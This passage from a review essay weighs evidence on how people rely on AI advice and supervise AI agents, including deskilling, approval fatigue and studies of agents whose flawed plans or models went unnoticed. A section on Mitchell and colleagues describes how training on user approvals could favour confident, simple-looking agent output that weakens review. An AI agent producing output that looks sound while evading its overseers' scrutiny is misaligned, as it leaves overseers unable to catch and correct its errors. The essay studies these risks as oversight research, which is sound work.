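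Kong and colleagues also derived conditions under which a more capable machine makes the pair less accurate. In their model, a person adds up her own evidence and the machine's. If she and the machine both rely on the same clue, such as the hum of a pump motor, and she treats the machine's answer as independent confirmation, she counts that clue twice. If their evidence overlaps enough, a better machine can give her more evidence to count twice.

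Their formula also implies that double-counting does limited harm. If a user gives the machine's evidence full weight but no more, the pair can do worse than she would alone only when the machine's evidence is weaker than hers. A user who is right 76% of the time alone would fall to about 75% at worst. Double-counting is therefore a poor reason to worry about a machine much stronger than its user. The greater danger in that case is that she gives it too little weight.

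Some teams of people and AI do outperform the AI alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with just over a third for people alone. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have yielded about 75%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant generally did better than either the reviewers or the assistant alone, although the assistant alone outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that finding was exploratory.

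These results leave room for people to contribute, but possibly less as models improve. A current model would probably answer nearly all the questions in the GPT-4o and Llama dataset correctly, so a person could add very little and might well make the answers worse. An employer with a strong enough machine might decide to remove the person rather than follow Woods and redesign how the two work together.

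### When the problem was getting anyone to use the machine

Woods noted in 1985 that the builders of expert systems also worried about underreliance. But even if an expert system was accurate and its explanations were persuasive, people might not find it worth the effort to use.

One reason, according to Senator, is that the problems these systems solved were often a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed well didn't save much effort. In large companies, an expert system also had to work closely with the company's transaction databases.

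Most of the measurements come from later diagnostic programs. To use them, doctors had to notice that they needed advice, stop what they were doing and type in their findings. In *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017) wrote that such programs were still not widely used, mainly because they were awkward and fitted badly into clinical work.

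The gap between a program's accuracy and its benefit to users is much older than GPT-4, and accuracy alone didn't close it. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* describes early tests of ISABEL, a program whose suggestions included the final diagnosis in 95% of cases when a developer entered the findings. Including the diagnosis somewhere in a list is much easier than ranking it first. ISABEL's evaluators warned that clinicians might still not benefit. They had reason to be cautious, since *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* cites a laboratory study of two earlier programs, QMR and ILIAD, in which users added a correct diagnosis in only 6.5% of episodes.

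*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* tested a way around this problem on 297 family doctors. Those who automatically saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information were about 6 percentage points more accurate than those without help. Doctors who gave a diagnosis first and then saw the alternatives did not improve significantly. This is another reason to doubt that answering first is always better, since a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may be unwilling to change it.

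Non-use also affects what we can conclude from the old reliance studies, because they gave participants a machine that many people outside the laboratory would never have turned on. Suppose a program improves doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points when they consult it, but they consult it for only one eligible patient in ten. Accuracy across all eligible patients then rises by only two points. Any harm from bad advice shrinks in the same proportion, so the old studies could have been right about overreliance even if underreliance was the larger problem in practice.

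Modern trials have the same limitation. In the kidney trial, GPT-5's suggestions appeared whether or not a participant would have asked for them, and 39% of the participants never used language models otherwise. Such a trial can show how people respond to advice once they see it, but not how often they would look for it. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues could choose more freely how to use GPT-4, but they knew they were in a study of it, which may be why they all tried it.

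People who choose to use an assistant also decide what to ask it. They will often ask about things they can't work out themselves, and those are the answers they are least able to check. A trial that gives every participant the same cases includes some they could have solved alone, so it may overestimate how many errors users catch in everyday life and underestimate how much they gain from right answers. Telling participants to use a tool could have the opposite effect if they take the instruction as an endorsement by the experimenters.

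### Rare errors and costly ones

The strongest objection to accepting a good machine's answers may be that people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and judged them less well, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. Legal risk could weaken vigilance further. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

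Lost vigilance does limited harm when a machine is very accurate. If the user of the 95% machine stops checking altogether, she accepts five errors instead of four, which is still far fewer than the 12 accepted by the careful user of the 70% machine. Lost vigilance is more dangerous when a machine improves only moderately. If the 70% machine improves to 85% and its user stops checking, she accepts 15 errors instead of 12. With these figures, the machine has to be right at least 88% of the time for a user who never checks to accept no more errors than the careful user did.

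A more serious objection is that some errors do more harm than others. Users accept 12 of the weaker machine's errors and four of the stronger machine's, so the stronger machine does as much harm in total if its accepted errors are three times as harmful on average. That is not hard to reach, because one missed haemorrhage could easily do more harm than a dozen unnecessary blood tests. If the weaker machine's 12 errors each do 1 unit of harm, the total is 12. If three of the stronger machine's errors also do 1 unit each but the fourth does 10, the total is 13.

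The comparison of models with physicians on 150 cases gives some evidence against the fear that a more accurate model makes fewer but worse mistakes. Claude Opus received about a quarter as many poor and very poor verdicts as the physicians did. If the fear were right, that advantage should have been much smaller. But 150 cases are too few to reveal much about a disaster that happens once in a thousand cases.

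Test cases may also be easier for a model than real ones, because someone has already gathered and arranged the facts. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, it found that models beat human comparators in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now out of date, so the figure is better evidence of the risk of relying on tidy test cases than of what current models can do.

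A machine's errors also cluster, so its average accuracy can be a bad guide to a particular case. Suppose the 95% machine is right on 89 of 90 ordinary cases and six of ten unusual ones. Someone with an ordinary case should nearly always accept the answer, but the answer to an unusual case has only a 60% chance of being right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, errors clustered in the 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, and it got 76 of them wrong.

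People don't reliably correct the machine's mistakes in such clusters. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older dataset in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't discuss them with it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from questions it got right. By contrast, people who could talk to GPT-4o or Llama improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone. Some of that gain may have come from the model doing better over a conversation than in a single attempt.

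The case for accepting a strong machine's answers holds for ordinary questions with modest stakes, but not for unusual or dangerous ones. Users often can't tell which answers are wrong, but they usually have some idea of how much harm a mistake would do. Checking 100 answers from the 70% machine in the opening example prevents 18 accepted errors, while checking 100 from the 95% machine prevents one. If each check takes the same effort, the stakes have to be 18 times as high for checking the 95% machine to be equally worthwhile, even before counting the right answers that checking leads users to reject. The stakes may well be that high for a drug dose, but they almost never are for a restaurant recommendation.

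## What did the expert-system studies never test?

Most people in the expert-system experiments had training in the task. They worked in short sessions on questions that nearly always had an agreed right answer, and the program only gave advice. People now ask language-model assistants about unfamiliar subjects and about decisions nobody can mark as right or wrong. Many use an assistant every day for months, and some let it carry out the work. The old findings may well extend to some of these uses, but the experiments can't show that they do.

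### Questions with no agreed right answer

One of the flight planner's four cases had no clearly right answer, but Layton and his colleagues could still compare routes by time, fuel and distance from the storm. Researchers have much less to measure when someone asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain why the usual measures of reliance work badly for such requests. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the machine's. Another is how often people give one answer, see a different one from the machine and switch to it. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

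$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{machine's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the technician expects a pump repair to take four hours, the machine's estimate is eight, and she settles on five, the weight of advice is 0.25.

Now suppose she asks an assistant to draft a letter to the pump's owner. She keeps the apology, deletes an offer of a refund, and restates in her own words the assistant's suggestion that the owner misused the pump. She had no earlier draft of her own, so she had nothing to switch from. Counting the words she copied would miss the accusation, which may be the most important thing she took from the assistant.

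Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the meaning as well as the wording of drafts, at the sentence and paragraph level, and tracking the assistant's influence from one exchange to the next. They also propose judging reliance by its results. A person relies appropriately if she uses the assistant and gets the outcome she wanted, and overrelies if she uses it and doesn't get that outcome. She underrelies if she fails without it when using it would have worked.

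This definition doesn't need an answer key, but it mixes up judgment and luck. A user who takes a job on sound advice counts as having overrelied if the company goes bankrupt a month later. Asking users whether they are satisfied isn't much better, since people found a chatbot equally helpful whether it endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. Researchers can't calculate d′ for questions like these, so they can't say whether users are better or worse at telling good advice from bad than they were with expert systems.

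### Does long use cost people their skills?

In 1985, Woods asked what determines whether people who work with a machine expert can develop or keep the skill they need to filter its output. He also reported that some developers of diagnostic systems saw a commercial reason not to teach users anything, because a technician who learned from good explanations might leave and compete with her employer.

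The experiments of the period couldn't answer his question, because a pilot who works through four cases in one session has no time to forget how to plan a route. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three things that could happen over a longer time. Deskilling is losing an ability one already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because the machine does the work people would normally learn it from. Mis-skilling is learning the machine's mistakes.

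Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments in which people used GPT-5 for part of a session and then lost it without warning. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without the assistant, then three more without it. The assistant already had the solutions. The other two had a similar design. Cohen's d, in the last column, is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a different measure from d′.

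| Task | People analysed | Correct after losing the AI | Correct in the control group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions therefore removed more weak participants from the control group than from the assistant group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the effect was less than half as large.

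In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers got 65% right afterwards, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the 37 who reported not using it at all got 89% right, 12 points more than the control group, which had no help from AI either. The people who chose to work alone were probably better at fractions or more motivated, and similar differences could explain some of the advantage of asking for hints.

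The control group had also just practised on all the earlier problems, while many people with the assistant had not. Adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so these experiments are better evidence that people miss out on practice than that they lose a skill. Giving up also contributed. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up.

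*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap on logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Again, the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked for help more often.

Some trials waited longer or taught people something new. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

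- **School mathematics:** Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary tutor raised scores by 48% during practice but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on the exam.
- **A new programming library:** Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned it with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (d of about 0.74).
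- **Retention after 45 days:** Barcaui tested 120 people without warning. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- **Retention after a week:** Contractor and Reyes found the opposite among 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a test without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.
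- **Practice with feedback:** Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures.

The last result fits Woods's preference for critiquing, though here the benefit was to the person's own skill. Fan concludes that effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that they seem to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. No trial in the review randomly assigned how much thinking people did, because researchers assigned only a type of assistant, or access to one, and people then decided how hard to think.

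Evidence from longer use is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Among most users, practice records that looked more AI-assisted were associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Strong programmers may use AI to supplement their practice while others use it as a substitute, but ambition or talent could also explain the difference.

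The best-known evidence of deskilling in professionals comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detector for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the detector and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

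*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out the objections. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. The detector was a narrow image-recognition tool, so even a solid result would be better evidence about expert systems than about language models.

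How much a loss of skill matters depends on whether the machine is available and right. Suppose a machine is 90% accurate and its user is right 75% of the time when working alone. If she accepts 90% of the machine's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, the formula for joint accuracy gives about 91% for the pair. If her own accuracy falls to 60% and she starts accepting 90% of all the machine's answers, the pair's accuracy falls only to 87%. But on the cases the machine gets wrong, her accuracy falls from 37.5% to 6%. Someone looking only at the overall results would hardly notice that she now corrects almost none of the machine's errors.

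Ibrahim and colleagues accept that some losses of skill are harmless, as when people with calculators get worse at mental arithmetic, a narrow skill that calculators perform very reliably. They worry more about language models because people use them for reasoning, writing and judgment, and someone who loses those abilities may also become worse at evaluating the model. That distinction makes sense, but the experiments so far have mostly tested narrow skills such as fractions.

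### Do findings from professionals extend to novices?

Expertise depends on the subject as well as the person. Fan notes that a professional programmer is a learner when she starts using an unfamiliar library. Assistants make this more common because they let people attempt work they couldn't have started alone.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared experts and novices directly. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had half an hour to do a data-science task with an AI agent, an assistant that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their ratings of their own data-science skills.

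The task came from a real job assessment. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that didn't record who had left. The instructions mentioned this gap, so participants needed to construct a reasonable substitute for the missing record. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it defined leaving from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it. The resulting model looked about 90% accurate but had only recovered the agent's definition.

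Fifteen participants, six experts and nine novices, produced a model. Four of the experts' models and seven of the novices' had this flaw, and none of the 11 people who built them noticed it. Fifteen people are too few to tell whether experts and novices differed in how often they made the error.

Experts understood their work better, averaging 51% when asked what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts who understood little had left nearly everything to the agent. Novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete. Across all participants, staying more involved correlated with understanding more (0.73) and finishing less (−0.59). The half-hour limit probably strengthened that trade-off.

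The direction of the old findings seems to extend to novices, who let a serious flaw through just as the experts did. Advice to take an active part applies less well to them. One novice, a senior designer, spent the session asking the agent sensible questions but finished with almost nothing built and couldn't recall the explanations afterwards. Novices may also not realise how passive they are. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they would be, compared with three of the eight experts.

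The agent did not cause all of the missed errors. Participants also reviewed a flawed report without any AI, and none noticed that its text never said two measures were almost unrelated, even though the report contained the figures.

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. Their novices were also experienced professionals in other fields, so the study can't show how members of the public would do. The ten medical scenarios are better evidence about the public. In those scenarios, people without training could hardly tell a model's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

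### From judging an answer to supervising a process

When an assistant gives advice, nothing happens until the user acts on it. Suppose the technician instead gives an agent access to the maintenance system. It reads the log, wrongly concludes that the bearing has seized, orders a new one, books a shutdown and updates the pump's record. The plant pays for a bearing it doesn't need and loses the pump for a day, and the false entry may mislead whoever reads the record next.

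A user supervising an agent could approve every action, watch the agent work, or inspect the result at the end. Suppose a task takes 20 actions, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The agent will finish without a mistake about 67% of the time. If the user checks every action and catches 60% of the mistakes, that rises to about 85%. But if the user also rejects 10% of the correct actions, they will interrupt the agent wrongly about twice per task. These needless interruptions give the user a good reason to start approving actions without reading them.

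Someone supervising an agent also has more to keep track of than someone judging a single answer. An action can be reasonable in itself but wrong given what the agent did five steps earlier. To notice that, the supervisor needs to know the goal, the plan and the current state of the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators of chemical plants and aircraft faced a similar change decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human operator's contribution both more important and harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is often an arbitrary collection of tasks. The most important are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

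Taking over from the machine requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long period of watching the machine. The operator is also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

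Taking over from a machine also requires knowing the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

If a computer is used to make decisions because it can consider more factors than a person, the person monitoring it can't check those decisions properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

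Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also noted that the operators of her day had learned their skills before automation, and that later generations would not have done so. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

She bases her argument on other people's studies and on examples from industry. She gives the cause and direction of the effect but not its size, so an employer can't use her paper to work out how much practice people need or how quickly they lose their skills.

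### Applying the ironies to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to language-model agents, where they say "oversight degrades the overseer". The user is supposed to do her own work and also act as a safeguard. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can review them, and it keeps asking for permission. She tires of approving requests and stops reading them closely. She also does less of the underlying work, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to recognise a bad request.

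They also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers may train or evaluate agents using signals such as how often users approve an action. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training could favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, making careful review even less likely.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user must authorise as the work proceeds. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people seldom study explanations and that judging them takes skills people may be losing. Others expect better-aligned agents to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues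 reply that current safety rules still require supervision and that no one has yet shown it to be unnecessary.

The argument is plausible, but its central claim needs better evidence. The most direct test would measure how well people catch an agent's mistakes before and after months of using one. Mitchell and colleagues rely instead on findings such as the disputed colonoscopy study, an experiment on brain activity during essay writing, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. These give some support to parts of the argument but don't show that supervising agents makes people worse at catching their mistakes. Users might also improve, at least for a while, as they learn which mistakes their agent tends to make.

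Several of their remedies would be familiar to human-factors researchers. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, review related actions together and regularly do the task without AI. Employers could also routinely insert known errors into the agent's work, as laboratory studies do, to see whether reviewers catch them. That would at least produce the missing data, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse it to monitor staff.

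Forty years after describing the hypothetical consultant, Woods also writes about agents in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025). He argues that people will give more authority to more capable machines, so the consequences will be larger when those machines misbehave. He draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which do the right thing according to their model of the world but can't detect when the model no longer fits. This is the same problem of brittleness, but an agent also acts on its conclusions.

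Woods draws on a study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, automated systems counteracted the crew's attempts to fix a problem. One system could also hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Crews didn't always know which system was in control. But they were also central to resolving the problems, mostly by changing which systems were active.

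Woods therefore focuses more on whether people and several machines can coordinate when something unexpected happens than on whether a person accepts a bad answer. He wants displays that show what the machines will do next, and tests that disrupt the joint work. The 18 cases are good evidence of how coordination can fail, but they can't show how often it does, because the sample didn't include flights where everything went well.

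### Do people notice a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how 248 people supervised an AI agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. It wrote a plan for an everyday task, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

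Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. Across the four groups, 75% to 97% judged the good plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, average trust was 87% for both good and flawed plans, which gives a d′ of zero.

The problem with this measure is that flawed plans sometimes worked and good ones sometimes failed. Comparing trust with the actual outcome is fairer. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the 63 people who had no control over the agent, and the last column comes from the 60 who could intervene in both stages.

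| Task | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome without control | Correct outcome with control of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt (flawed plan) | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change an alarm | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% | 22% |

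Trust hardly changed even though success ranged from 0% to 98%. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have known about the mismatch from the plan alone, so some of the misplaced trust was reasonable.

Supervision raised the average outcome only from 54% to 56%. People fixed some of the currency exchanges and trips, but they broke some of the alarms by editing a plan that was already right. Taking part in both stages also took more mental effort. More control didn't make people better at judging afterward whether the agent had succeeded; they were right roughly 65% of the time at every level of control.

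A current model would probably do most of these tasks correctly, so supervisors would have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. The study also lasted only about half an hour, which is too short to test whether supervising agents erodes skill. Its results do suggest that people can be poor supervisors before their skills have had time to fade.

### Is an agent more like an autopilot or an adviser?

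Studies of automated control seem a better guide to agents in one important respect, because both involve machines that act unless someone stops them. If a user ignores an expert system's advice, nothing happens, but an agent may send an email while the user is ignoring it. The expert-system experiments did not test timing, awareness of the current situation or the ability to take over, all of which matter for agents. Woods suggested in 1985 that research on highly automated process control was a starting point for thinking about automated decisions.

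Ma and colleagues observed something close to Bainbridge's problem. One expert handed the task to three secondary agents, didn't look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before he could review the result. Another participant said it was hard to go back into a process that AI had built, and that he would have known where to look if he had explored the data himself.

There are also good reasons to prefer the advice studies. Many agents stop and ask for approval, and a plan awaiting approval is a piece of advice. The flight planner's eastern route and the flawed currency plan caused similar trouble because both looked reasonable and people found too few of their faults. Software users can often think for hours before deciding, and they can undo many of the software's actions, while a pilot or a reactor operator may have only seconds.

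Control studies were also about operators who had trained for years on one plant and had instruments that showed whether pressure or temperature was normal. An agent's user may have no training, and there is no normal reading for a legal brief or a program. She has to judge the content, as users of expert systems did. Some of Bainbridge's evidence concerns the timing of physical adjustments, which has no obvious equivalent when someone supervises an agent that writes reports.

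Loss of skill doesn't support either side, because Bainbridge expected advice to cause it too. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's instructions gets no practice in thinking and reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself.

Which studies are the better guide therefore depends mostly on whether the agent waits for approval. When it pauses at a few important decisions, the advice studies apply fairly directly, including the risk that people consider a proposal carefully and still accept a bad one. When it runs for hours or asks for approval so often that nobody reads the requests, the control studies are more relevant. Many agents let users turn approvals off, so the same person can move from one situation to the other by changing a setting.
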